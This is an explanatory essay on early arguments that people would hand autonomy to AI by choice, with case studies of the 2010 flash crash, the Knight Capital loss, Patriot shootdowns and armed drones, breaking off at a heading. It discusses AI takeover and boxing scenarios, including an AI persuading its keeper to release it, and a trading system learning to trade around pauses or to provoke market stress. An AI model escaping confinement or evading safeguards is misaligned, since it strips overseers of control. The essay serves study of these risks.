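# Early arguments that people would hand autonomy and power to AI systems by choice

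## The claim that AI would be given power and not have to take it

Most early writing on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence described a machine escaping its makers' attempts to contain it. In the 2010s, a small group of writers argued that this struggle might never happen, because firms, armies and ordinary users would have their own reasons to let an AI act freely. A dangerous system would then not need to escape, since people would give it control, mostly in small steps that each seemed sensible to whoever took them.

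### The escape story

The older picture concerns artificial general intelligence, or AGI. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for keeping such systems safe, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) use the term for an AI that performs at or above human level across a wide range of tasks, including new ones. A program that can only play chess is "narrow" AI, however well it plays, while an AGI could also learn bookkeeping or a job that nobody had prepared it for.

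Sotala, in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), summarized the usual scenario in one sentence: a research group develops an AGI, which becomes superintelligent (far more capable than any person), escapes from its creators, and takes over the world.

Fuller versions explain why the takeover would go badly for people. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, summarized one in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of a nonprofit that worked on AI risk. As Karnofsky understood the institute's view, an AGI might arrive within 20 to 100 years. It would probably have a utility function, a rule that scores possible states of the world, and would act to raise the score. Its superior intelligence would let it reshape the world to that end, and humans could not stop it. The things people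 value are a tiny subset of what a utility function could reward, so one written without great care would probably leave no room for them. Karnofsky thought this argument skipped important steps, but it was the one people in the field were debating.

Anyone who accepts the story that an AI would take power will want to confine it securely. Confinement, or "boxing", means keeping an AI in a restricted environment so that it can affect the world only through channels its makers allow. For example, a boxed AGI might run on a computer with no network connection, and its only output might be text that one researcher reads on one screen. To get out, it would have to persuade the researcher to help or find a hole in the security.

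An Oracle AI, which is similar to a boxed AI, only answers questions. A researcher with two possible cures for cancer might ask it which to pursue first, then do all the laboratory work herself.

Writers in those years put much effort into the question of whether people could confine an AI smarter than themselves. Sotala (2016) pointed out in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* that they were all assuming the AI's builders would want to confine it.

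### The rival claim, step by step

Without that assumption, the route to disaster looks different:

1. A system that acts unaided is worth more to its owner than one that waits for approval.
2. Someone therefore frees it.
3. Others follow, or they lose out.
4. The system's flaws now act directly on the world, and withdrawing it has become costly.

The first step rests on a distinction between tools and agents that Karnofsky had drawn in his critique. A tool AI works out and displays options and leaves the choice and the action to a person. An agent AI carries out the actions it selects. Karnofsky wrote the two down as short programs. Both begin by calculating which action *A* would maximize some parameter *P*, given a set of data *D*. The tool's second instruction is to summarize the calculation for the user, including what *A* is, what it would probably lead to and which other actions also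 score well. The agent's second instruction is to execute *A*. Google Maps, which shows a driver the best route, is a tool in this sense, and a self-driving car is an agent. (Whether the line stays that clean in a very capable system was the subject of a dispute of its own.)

A program that acts without approval would be worth more than one that needs it, because human review becomes less useful as the software improves. Suppose a wholesaler's software proposes stock orders every morning, and a manager approves 99 out of 100 unchanged. The firm pays her salary and waits a few hours for her review, and in return it gets one corrected order in a hundred. If the software improves until she corrects only one in a thousand, the salary and the delay stay the same while the benefit shrinks. At some point the owner will calculate whether her review is still worth paying for. Sotala and Yampolskiy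 made the general point that restrictions limit an AGI's usefulness, because one free to act could serve its creators more effectively.

Voluntary release, the second step, is the decision of an AI's makers, owners or users to let it act without their approval. Only one of them has to make that decision. Sotala observed that a cautious group may confine its AI perfectly and still gain little if another group later frees its own AI on purpose. Release is also technically easy. Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as differing by one instruction, and Sotala and Yampolskiy judged that an owner could turn an oracle into a free-acting system fairly easily.

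Competitive pressure, the loss an actor expects if it keeps human control while its rivals give it up, drives the third step. Suppose a second wholesaler lets its software order stock immediately, day and night. The first now has slower deliveries and still pays a manager's salary, so its owner may drop the manager even if he would rather keep her. Sotala expected such pressures to appear first while AI systems were "still comfortably narrow" and to grow as they became more general. If he was right about this order, the habit of letting software act would be well established before anyone built an AGI.

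The fourth step contains two claims, one about errors and one about dependence. A person who reviews a program's proposals can stop a bad one, but without that person the program carries it out. Sotala and Yampolskiy noted that narrow systems were already taking harmful actions before a supervisor could react. They also wrote that as people come to rely on AGIs, replacing them becomes increasingly difficult, even if the AGIs stop being obedient. In the wholesaler's case, the old managers have found other jobs, and suppliers have built their own systems around the automatic orders. Sotala later described the same dependence across a society, in a scenario he called the gradual takeover. Corporations, governments and individuals turn functions over to narrow AIs, and upgrades push some of these to general intelligence. Everybody knows that it is risky to let them run things, but by then "a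 lot of stuff is built around them".

This story requires less of the AI than the escape story does. The AI doesn't need to be good at manipulation or want to get out, and it may not even need to be superintelligent. It still needs a flaw, because if the freed systems reliably did what their owners and everyone else wanted, the first three steps would describe ordinary automation and the fourth would do no harm. The claim therefore doesn't change the technical problem of building a safe AI, but if it is right, people can't count on an unsafe one staying confined in the meantime.

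The argument can also fail at any step. An owner who is liable for the occasional bad order may decide that a human manager is worth her salary. The law may require a manager's signature, or customers may prefer a firm that still employs one. And some automation is easy to undo.

Karnofsky, who had heard a version of the claim by 2012, raised a different difficulty. Some people had told him that humans would choose to build agents in order to gain power quickly and outrace other teams. He replied that, if so, anyone greedy enough to do that would be unlikely to slow down to apply a theory of safe AI design, so the sensible response would be security measures that stop people from launching unsafe agents. He allowed that the danger might come from the owner's decision, and mainly proposed a different remedy.

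### One route among several

Sotala made a disjunctive argument that several separate routes, including voluntary release, lead to the same outcome, so blocking one leaves the others open. In Sotala's account, an AI might escape, its owners might free it, or it might stay in its box and end up making the decisions anyway because everyone follows its advice.

He was answering critics who said that AI risk scenarios were improbable because they were long chains of events, each of which had to come true. The arithmetic behind this complaint is sound. To use made-up numbers, a scenario with four steps, each 70% likely given the ones before it, has a chance of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. But if there are three independent routes at 24% each, the chance that at least one of them happens is 1 − 0.76³, or about 56%.

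Two cautions apply to that second figure. The routes are not fully independent, because they all fail if nobody builds a capable and flawed AI. Voluntary release is also a four-step chain itself, so the complaint applies to it too. Its likelihood depends on whether people behave as the four steps describe, not on whether the larger argument is disjunctive.

### In, on and out of the loop

So far release has looked like a switch with two positions. In practice there are stages, and the usual names for them come from the debate over military robots. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorted robotic weapons by the part a person plays:

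- With a human **in the loop**, the machine uses force only when a person commands it. South Korea's SGR-1 sentry robot, which the country began testing along its border with the North in 2010, could detect people by heat and motion but needed a soldier's order to fire.
- With a human **on the loop**, the machine selects and engages targets while a person watches and can override it. The crew of the C-RAM, an American gun that shoots down incoming rockets, has little more than a veto once the system is running.
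- With a human **out of the loop**, no person can step in before the action. Human Rights Watch held that such weapons did not yet exist, though an engineering journal had reported that the SGR-1 had an automatic mode in which it could decide for itself.

The same three terms apply to civilian software. The wholesaler's manager is in the loop if she approves each order, on the loop if orders go out unless she cancels them, and out of the loop if she only reads about them the next day.

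However, a person's official role can be misleading about how much control they have. Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous even with a person on the loop, if the supervision was too limited to make a practical difference. A person in the loop can also have little real control. They may rubber-stamp a machine's proposals, approving them without checking, like a driver who turns wherever the navigation voice directs. They may also show automation bias, the measured tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong, as when the same driver steers past a "road closed" sign. Either way, a system can gain control that its owner never decided to give up.

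### Release by choice and release by criminals

The argument of the 2010s is about the owner in the four-step claim, who wants a better-run business or a faster air defence and either considers the risk acceptable or hasn't noticed it. What he does may be legal, and his shareholders may insist on it. A terrorist who releases an AI to kill people also does so voluntarily, but Sotala listed criminal and terrorist release as a separate route from release for profit or under competition. The two call for different defences, since police work, export controls and locked doors are meant for people who want to cause harm.

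### Earlier versions

The idea that people might give way to machines without a fight is much older. In 2000 Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, brought one version of it to a wide readership in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired* magazine. Joy (2000) quoted at length a passage from a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil's readers learned only on turning the page that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people over 17 years. Kaczynski had wounded one of Joy's friends, and Joy considered his actions murderous, but he saw some merit in the reasoning.

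In Kaczynski's argument, people let machines make more of their decisions because the machines' decisions bring better results. As society grows more complex, the decisions that keep it running become too difficult for humans to make intelligently. The machines are then in effective control, and nobody can switch them off, because people depend on them so heavily that doing so "would amount to suicide". Kaczynski explicitly described this as a drift, not a voluntary transfer by humans or a seizure of power by machines.

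Kaczynski's argument is similar to the later claim but not identical. His drift has the first and fourth steps, better results and then dependence, with no identifiable moment when anyone decides to give up control. Writers in the 2010s instead described separate decisions by particular actors with particular motives, such as a trading firm that wants speed or a general who is short of staff. Their version is easier to test because one can check whether trading firms and generals make such decisions.

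Joy found a different form of the missing competition in the work of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who imagined fully automated industries competing among themselves for matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford them. Moravec added that governments could use taxes to keep people comfortable on the proceeds of robot labour, "perhaps for a long while". The argument that people would give AI power by following its advice also has an early source. In 1992 Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn warned that doctors might find it increasingly hard to go against a medical computer program's recommendations.

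### The writers and their cases

Part of Karnofsky's role in the later argument was to supply the opposing view, that AGI could, and by default would, work as a tool. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute replied the same year in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), pointing out that most software already acts without asking anyone, because human advice usually costs too much or adds too little. Kaj Sotala, a researcher at the same institute (by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, gathered the scattered reasons for release in their 2015 survey, and Sotala expanded the list in 2016 and 2018. For the military reasons, they drew on the machine ethicists Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who had noted that the US armed forces aimed to move their operators from "in" the loop to "on" it.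 The pseudonymous essayist Gwern made the most sweeping case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), arguing that agents would beat tools in the market and also end up more intelligent.

All of them argued from examples, which are examined below: trading algorithms, missile defences and armed drones, medical advice systems, Google Maps, and companies that software could run. They chose these examples because they fitted the argument, so the examples are not a representative sample of automation. Sotala and Yampolskiy said openly that they had in mind fields with high stakes, an opponent and a need to act fast. Their first example was high-frequency trading, where programs make decisions within fractions of a second.

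## Trading algorithms: the flash crash of 2010 and the Knight Capital loss of 2012

Trading firms had let software act without human approval for years before anyone cited them in an argument about AI. A high-frequency trading firm buys and sells the same few shares or contracts all day, rarely holds a large position for long, and earns a tiny amount per trade. Its programs choose and send the orders, which makes them agents in Karnofsky's sense, although very narrow ones.

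Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash* (2017), studied how such programs traded the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. One contract was worth about $50,000 in May 2010. The researchers had exchange records for every account that traded over four days, more than 15,000 in all, and classed 16 of them as high-frequency traders. On the three ordinary days in the sample, those 16 accounts did about a third of all the trading.

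In the second after these accounts bought, the price rose by an average of 17% of a tick, the smallest amount it can move. A tick is worth $12.50 per contract, so the average rise was worth about $2 per contract. A manager who needed three seconds to approve the purchase would have missed most of that rise and would have cost more than $2.

Slow traders also lose money to fast ones. Suppose some news makes the contract worth one tick more. Anybody still offering to sell at the old price has to withdraw the offer before a faster trader accepts it. Kirilenko and colleagues looked at purchases that took up a standing offer. The high-frequency accounts made 34% of these overall, but 58% of the last hundred contracts before a price rise and only 15% of the first hundred after it. That is the pattern one would expect if they were picking off outdated offers. A firm that put a human check in front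 of its program would leave its own outdated offers standing for rivals to take, so competitive pressure here is about as strong as it gets. (Gwern later generalized the point into a speed limit for any system that waits for a person.)

### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010 US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, in what traders soon called the flash crash. Staff from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated together and released their findings that September (CFTC web page, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*). The account below follows those findings, mostly as Kirilenko and colleagues quote them, and gives times in New York time.

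- 2:32 p.m.: A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection for shares it already owns. The market is already nervous.
- 2:41 to 2:44: The fund, the high-frequency traders and others are all selling, and the E-mini falls by about 3%, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.
- 2:45:13 to 2:45:27: High-frequency traders buy and resell contracts to one another at great speed. They trade more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, but their combined holdings grow by only about 200.
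- 2:45:28: Standing offers to buy have shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the morning's level. The exchange's computers pause trading for five seconds.
- 2:45:33: Trading resumes. The price steadies and soon starts to climb.
- 3:08: The E-mini is almost back to where it was before the fall.

The fund's program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts that the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. Normally this is a sensible way to avoid swamping the buyers, since heavy trading usually means that many people want to buy. But the total also included contracts that fast traders were passing back and forth. The 27,000 contracts traded in those 15 seconds would have called for selling another 2,430, although the fast traders had bought a net 200. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. The regulators' staff noted that the same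 fund had once before sold a position of this size, partly by hand and partly with programs that also took account of price and time. That time, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

A program also ended the fall in the E-mini. Many traders leave stop orders, instructions to sell if the price drops to a certain level. One such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-mini trades, had a safeguard that stopped matching buyers with sellers for five seconds if a chain of stop orders was about to move the price by more than six index points. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the market then reopened with an auction, as it did every morning.

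The pause did not cover shares. Other traders had been buying the cheap E-minis while selling the underlying shares, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market. Few buyers remained for many individual shares, and ordinary investors' stop orders were now adding to the sales. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40.

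After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel every trade made at a price 60% or more away from the 2:40 price, the SEC's chair told Congress that month. They cancelled nearly 21,000 trades, according to an Associated Press story carried by Investment Executive. The cutoff was harsh on some investors, because a sale at half the 2:40 price still stood.

### Whether the fast traders were to blame

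The official report did not name the fund, but the press identified it as Waddell & Reed. The firm replied that it was one of perhaps 250 investors trading the contract that day and had not meant to disrupt the market (CNN Money, 2010). Several people in the industry told Euromoney's *Securities trading* column that the fund's sale had not caused the crash.

Kirilenko and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether high-frequency traders did anything unusual while prices fell. They measured how these traders' holdings had moved with prices, second by second, over the previous three days, and checked whether that relationship changed during the fall. It did not change for the high-frequency traders, but it did for ordinary market makers, the slower accounts that also buy and sell all day.

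The high-frequency accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. Shortly before the pause, they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell further as they sold. The researchers drew no causal conclusion from this because prices and holdings affect each other. On this evidence, the fast traders did not start the crash, but by trading as they did on any other day, they probably made its last seconds steeper.

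The accident was unusual because the fund's program and the high-frequency programs all seem to have worked as designed. It resulted from how the programs interacted and from a sell instruction that left out the price, which the fund surely cared about.

Five years later the authorities identified another seller, Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house near Heathrow Airport. According to the complaint filed by the CFTC (2015), he used a program that typically placed four to six exceptionally large sell orders at once, each one price step from the next. This is spoofing, in which a trader places orders he intends to cancel, to make others expect a wave of selling and lower their own prices. In a settlement announced in the CFTC's *Release Number 7480-16* (2016), Sarao admitted manipulating the E-mini's price on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010. Fortune's *‘Flash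 Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016) reported that he also pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud. He had helped the government find other cheats, and in 2020 a judge gave him a year of home detention.

It is still unclear how much Sarao contributed to the crash. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) says only that his trades "may have contributed". His case is closer to criminal misuse than to the voluntary release that interested the AI writers, but it also shows a weakness of unsupervised systems. A program that simply responds to the list of orders does not check why the same huge orders keep appearing and vanishing, as a human trader might have.

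### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The flash crash was spread over thousands of accounts, but Knight Capital's loss two years later happened inside one company, so investigators could find out what the supervisors had been doing. Their findings are in the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying them.

Knight was a US broker that handled about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. Its router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange was due to start a scheme for small investors on 1 August, and Knight wrote new code so that its customers could take part.

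The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker attached to an order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. Power Peg had kept count of the shares it traded so that it could stop when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In late July 2012, a technician copying the new code onto the router's eight servers missed one. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

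When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which sent out small orders continuously because it no longer received notice when a customer's order was complete. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold another $3.15 billion that it did not own. Early reports put the loss at $440 million, and the SEC later put it at more than $460 million.

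Three-quarters of an hour is long enough for a person to act, so speed can't be the whole reason nobody stopped it. The first warnings came before the market opened, when an internal system began sending staff e-mails at about 8:01. It sent 97 of them, mentioning the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

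When the market opened, senior employees saw a huge position building up in one of Knight's accounts. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to any system that could block orders. The monitoring screen showed trades only after they had happened, and it fell behind in heavy trading. It gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so the people watching it had to remember them. The account also collected positions from several sources, which made it hard to tell where the new ones were coming from.

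Knight had no procedure telling employees when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians searched for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which left Power Peg on those servers as well and made the flood of orders worse.

Knight's staff were supervising the system and could intervene, but they couldn't identify the problem, and their best attempt to fix it made the error worse. One of Knight's trading groups had software that could have acted sooner, because it automatically shut down certain strategies when profits or losses passed a limit. The firm had also received a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether others could fail in a similar way.

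### What the AI risk writers drew from the two cases

Sotala and Yampolskiy used the flash crash as their example of narrow software that does harm before a supervisor can react. They claimed only that investigators had found that rapid automated trading contributed to the crash. Sotala later cited the Knight Capital loss as well. He argued that firms still trusted trading programs with enormous sums after seeing what could go wrong, so some companies would probably hand their whole business to an AI if the expected profit were large enough.

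The best supported part of this argument is that owners give up control where speed is profitable. In the E-mini market, the advantage lasts about a second, so no firm could compete for it if a person had to approve each order.

The evidence that errors happen too fast for supervisors to stop them is more mixed. Nobody could have intervened by hand during the 15 seconds before the pause on 6 May. At Knight, however, the SEC concluded that either a simple double-check of the installation or a procedure for handling the e-mails could have prevented the event, so ordinary carelessness explains much of what happened. Still, at the average rate of loss, supervisors who noticed the problem at once and stopped the system within a minute might have lost about $10 million.

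Knight is a poor example of a firm that knowingly accepted the danger. Its compliance department had reviewed its controls and concluded that they satisfied the law, but had never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned, so the managers had not weighed that risk against the profit. The chief executive signed a certificate in the belief that everything was in order. Sotala's inference fits the rest of the industry better, since other firms could read about Knight's loss and continued to trade by algorithm.

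### How far finance is a precedent

A sceptic could use the same events to argue that automation is manageable. The E-mini recovered in just over half an hour, an automatic safeguard halted the fall in five seconds, and the exchanges reversed the most absurd trades by the evening. Knight's mistake lost a great deal of money, but much of the damage fell on Knight itself.

Prices could recover because a share is a claim on a real company, and the companies were worth about as much at 2:46 as they had been at 2:30. Once the selling stopped, anyone trading on their own estimate of that value, by hand or by program, had a reason to buy. Nothing similar reverses the damage when an automated system breaks a factory or gives a patient the wrong drug.

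The pause worked because all trading in the E-mini went through one exchange. Shares trade on many exchanges, and no comparable halt stopped all of them that afternoon. Extreme trades in individual shares continued for some minutes after the E-mini had begun to recover. The market that could be halted in one place did better, but the comparison is rough because the two markets also differed in other ways.

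A central switch also deals with the competitive pressure, because halting trading for everyone leaves no firm behind. Finance's most useful lesson for the wider debate is probably that owners can be stuck in a race and still welcome an authority that can stop everyone. Most of the other fast contests that Sotala and Yampolskiy had in mind have no such authority. In a war, nobody can pause both sides for five seconds or undo a missile strike. A whole economy has courts and regulators, but they work over months and years.

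Even in finance, switching the programs off has a downside. The market makers on 6 May had limited capacity to hold unwanted contracts, and the official investigation found fewer of them active during parts of the crash. A firm that stops trading to protect itself is acting prudently, but when many firms stop at once, hardly anyone is left to buy. This is the dependence described in the fourth step of the argument, on the scale of a few minutes. A coordinated pause avoids the problem by stopping the sellers as well.

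Finally, the programs of 2010 were simple. The fund's program followed a rule about volume and could not anticipate or evade the safeguard. A more capable trading system might learn when pauses happen and trade ahead of them. The success of the five-second pause is good evidence that pauses work on simple programs like these, but much weaker evidence that they would work on software that responds strategically to being stopped.

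### The rules since then

The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010, six months after the flash crash. The rule requires brokers to have controls that block orders that look like errors or would exceed preset credit or capital limits. A broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year. The rule was already in force when Knight's router went wrong. Knight paid $12 million to settle charges that it had violated the rule, in the SEC's first enforcement action under it (SEC 2013).

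Other rules extended the idea of the pause. Since 2013 US exchanges have kept the price of each share within a band around its recent average, and they stop trading in it for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of the band. On 24 August 2015 this produced nearly 1,300 pauses, mostly in exchange-traded funds, which made it harder for traders to work out what the funds were worth. Since 2018 the European Union has required firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill" function that can cancel all their outstanding orders at once.

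Regulators have required people to set limits in advance and software to enforce them, since only software is quick enough, but none of these rules brings back human approval of each trade. That supports the AI risk writers on one point, because two public failures did not reverse the transfer of control. It also counts against the idea that owners must then simply hope for the best, because people still decide what the programs may not do.

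More recent warnings concern systems whose strategies nobody has written down. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that an AI trading model might learn that it profits from market stress and act to make it more likely. The committee also worried that firms using similar models could take similar positions and sell at the same time in a crisis. In December 2025 FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, listed AI agents that act without human validation and approval among the risks for its members in its 2026 oversight report. It suggested that firms consider where to keep a human in the loop.

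## Missile defences and armed drones: the argument from decision speed

In 1980 the US Navy first fitted a ship with a gun that could find, track and shoot at targets without human help. It did so because people react too slowly, as they do in the E-mini market. Traders have to be quick because other traders are, but in air defence the speed of the incoming missile sets the time limit, so the limit would apply even if no rival had automated anything.

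### Seconds to accept or override

Automatic defences such as the Navy's Phalanx gun follow a fixed sequence. Radar picks up an object, and a computer works out its speed and path and compares them with stored descriptions of threats. If they match, the computer calculates where a shell or interceptor missile could meet the object. It then fires, or recommends firing to an operator.

*Losing Humanity*, a Human Rights Watch report, described several of these systems, including the Mantis, which Germany designed to protect its bases in Afghanistan. The Mantis can open fire within 4.5 seconds of detecting a target about three kilometres away. A rocket travelling at 300 metres a second would cover that distance and land in ten seconds. If the gun took 4.5 seconds to fire and its shells took another two to reach the rocket, the operator would have 3.5 seconds to think. If the rocket travelled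 at 460 metres a second, the operator would have no time.

Israel's Iron Dome sends its recommendation to an operator, who must give the command to fire. But the operator has to decide almost at once or the interceptor will be too late. Peter W. Singer, a military analyst quoted by Human Rights Watch, said operators of the American C-RAM gun had half a second to override its computer. He added that few operators would challenge what they saw as the machine's better judgment.

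Singer also wrote that people take part in the C-RAM's decisions mainly when they program it. An operator with half a second has time to press a button but not to investigate, so the weapon depends heavily on how well its programmers described a threat months or years earlier.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot, a missile system for shooting down aircraft and other missiles, has two operating modes. In semi-automatic (in-the-loop) mode, it fires only if an operator authorizes the shot, and in automatic (on-the-loop) mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The crew can change modes with a switch.

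*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the Patriot's automatic mode to an older system called Safeguard. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s. Safeguard was meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit and nobody would have worried much about a wasted shot. The Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft. When the Army introduced it in 1984, the official guidance was not to use automatic mode.

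Upgrades from 1988 onward let the Patriot engage short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to approve each step. Crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army was delighted with the results. In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper on the known problems of supervising automated systems and urged caution, but this had no effect.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. The Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, and the crew fired in what they believed was self-defence. The pilot and navigator died. Britain's Ministry of Defence, in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), published the findings of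 the Royal Air Force's inquiry, which included these causes:

- The stored description of an anti-radiation missile covered many models from around the world, and a descending jet fitted it. The inquiry thought the description should have been limited to the threat from Iraq.
- The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered a coded "friend or foe" signal, had a fault that its crew didn't know about.
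- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a partial picture of the air traffic. (The inquiry called this "autonomous" operation, but it meant that the battery was cut off from headquarters.)
- The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

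The crew had about a minute to decide. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. US Central Command found that the crew had not been negligent, because they had followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement (reported in American Forces Press Service, 2004).

Afterwards, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left automatic mode on, though they could have turned it off, and put the launchers on standby so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Later in the campaign, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. In Hawley's reconstruction, the officer only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or forgot that the batteries were in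 automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

Hawley (2007) noted in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that the two shootdowns made up 18% of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units. The other nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence department, judged eight of those successful and the ninth probably successful, and called the missile defence as a whole a substantial success.

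The Defense Science Board also explained why a system could do so well against missiles and still endanger friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days, compared with nine missiles, or more than 4,000 sorties per missile. A hypothetical system that mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. The board found that the operating protocol was largely automatic, which suited a heavy missile attack but not this war. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

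### Who gave the Patriot its freedom

The Patriot case is closer to the gradual version of the release argument than to the version in which an owner chooses deliberately. Hawley wrote that developers and users "edged into" the situation over 25 years, as they added automation to deal with faster and more varied threats. Crews went from operating a weapon to supervising one, but their training did not change to match. In a briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that some of its officers' skills in tracking other air traffic had decayed because they had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years.

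A watchful supervisor might have caught either error, but it is hard to stay alert when almost nothing happens. The general who asked for Hawley's investigation described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concluded that people are very poor at this kind of supervision and that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

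Speed was only part of the problem. A minute is a long time compared with the half-second on the C-RAM, and waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. The Patriot crew hurried because a real anti-radiation missile would have killed them, and because the Army had taught them to hurry.

Control can also move back from the machine to people. After the second shootdown, the US Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, took away their authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its specific approval for each shot. The restriction was still broadly in place in 2017. Hawley considered it impractical against ballistic missiles, which often arrive before anyone could obtain permission, and noted that luckily no more of them came. So the Air Force could take back control at a time when doing so did little harm.

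### From in the loop to on the loop

Missile defences protect a particular place from objects that are clearly weapons. The writers on AI risk were also interested in armed drones, which can search for targets, including people. In 2012 these drones still needed a human command to fire.

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force UAS Flight Plan* of 2009 set out how this might change by 2047. It predicted that computers would shorten the cycle of observing, deciding and acting to millionths or billionths of a second, while people moved from "in the loop" to "on the loop" and monitored how the machines carried out certain decisions. Under the plan, machines could make lethal decisions only after political and military leaders had settled the legal and ethical questions. The plan also promised that people would be able to override a system instantly. A person can't override an action that takes a millionth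 of a second, so the plan could combine this speed with human control only if people set tight limits beforehand.

Wallach and Allen described the same transition, and Sotala and Yampolskiy used their account of the policy. Human Rights Watch found similar plans elsewhere in the US forces. For instance, a roadmap for ground vehicles gave "supervised autonomy" as the current goal and full autonomy as the ultimate one. Human Rights Watch also quoted the defence department's assurance that people would keep control over the use of force "for the foreseeable future", and pointed out that such wording allows the policy to change later.

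### Sparrow's three incentives

*Robots and respect* (Sparrow, 2016) gives the fullest account of why armed forces would want weapons that choose their own targets. Sparrow, a philosopher who supports a ban on such weapons, described three pressures towards them.

Remote control depends on communication links. A long-range drone sends so much data by satellite and radio that bandwidth limits how many can fly in one region. Only countries with satellites, or with allies who will share theirs, can fly these drones. An enemy can jam the signals or attack the satellites, which would probably be among the first targets in a war between industrial powers. Remote control is even harder for submarines, which have to stay silent before and during combat to avoid detection. Weapons that need no link avoid these problems, so a country could use more of them and lose fewer.

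The pace of combat is also increasing, especially between aircraft. Pilots may have to combine information from several sources and act on it within seconds, which already pushes the limits of the human nervous system. Sparrow thought that perhaps only autonomous weapons would react fast enough to survive in future combat.

Flying a drone is extremely boring most of the time, and tired or inattentive pilots cause accidents. Pilots also need training, salaries and medical care. Software might have fewer mishaps and eventually cost less.

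Some of these pressures favour automating flight rather than the decision to fire. The savings on operators come mainly from routine flying, and the accidents that Sparrow expected software to reduce happen at launch, at recovery and on the way to the battlefield. An air force could automate all of that and still leave the decision to fire to a person. Similarly, the U.S. Air Force hoped to cut the staff needed for transit flights by up to 40% by having one pilot handle several aircraft. But once the aircraft fly themselves, the remaining operators are there only to approve attacks, which makes the cost of human approval easy to see in a budget.

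Jamming is a more direct reason to let a drone decide whether to fire. If the link fails when the drone is ten seconds from a target, nobody can approve the strike, and the drone must either give up or continue by itself. Its owner has to choose which in advance. This applies even to a slow drone, so the military case for autonomy doesn't depend entirely on speed.

### The general rule about fast, hostile fields

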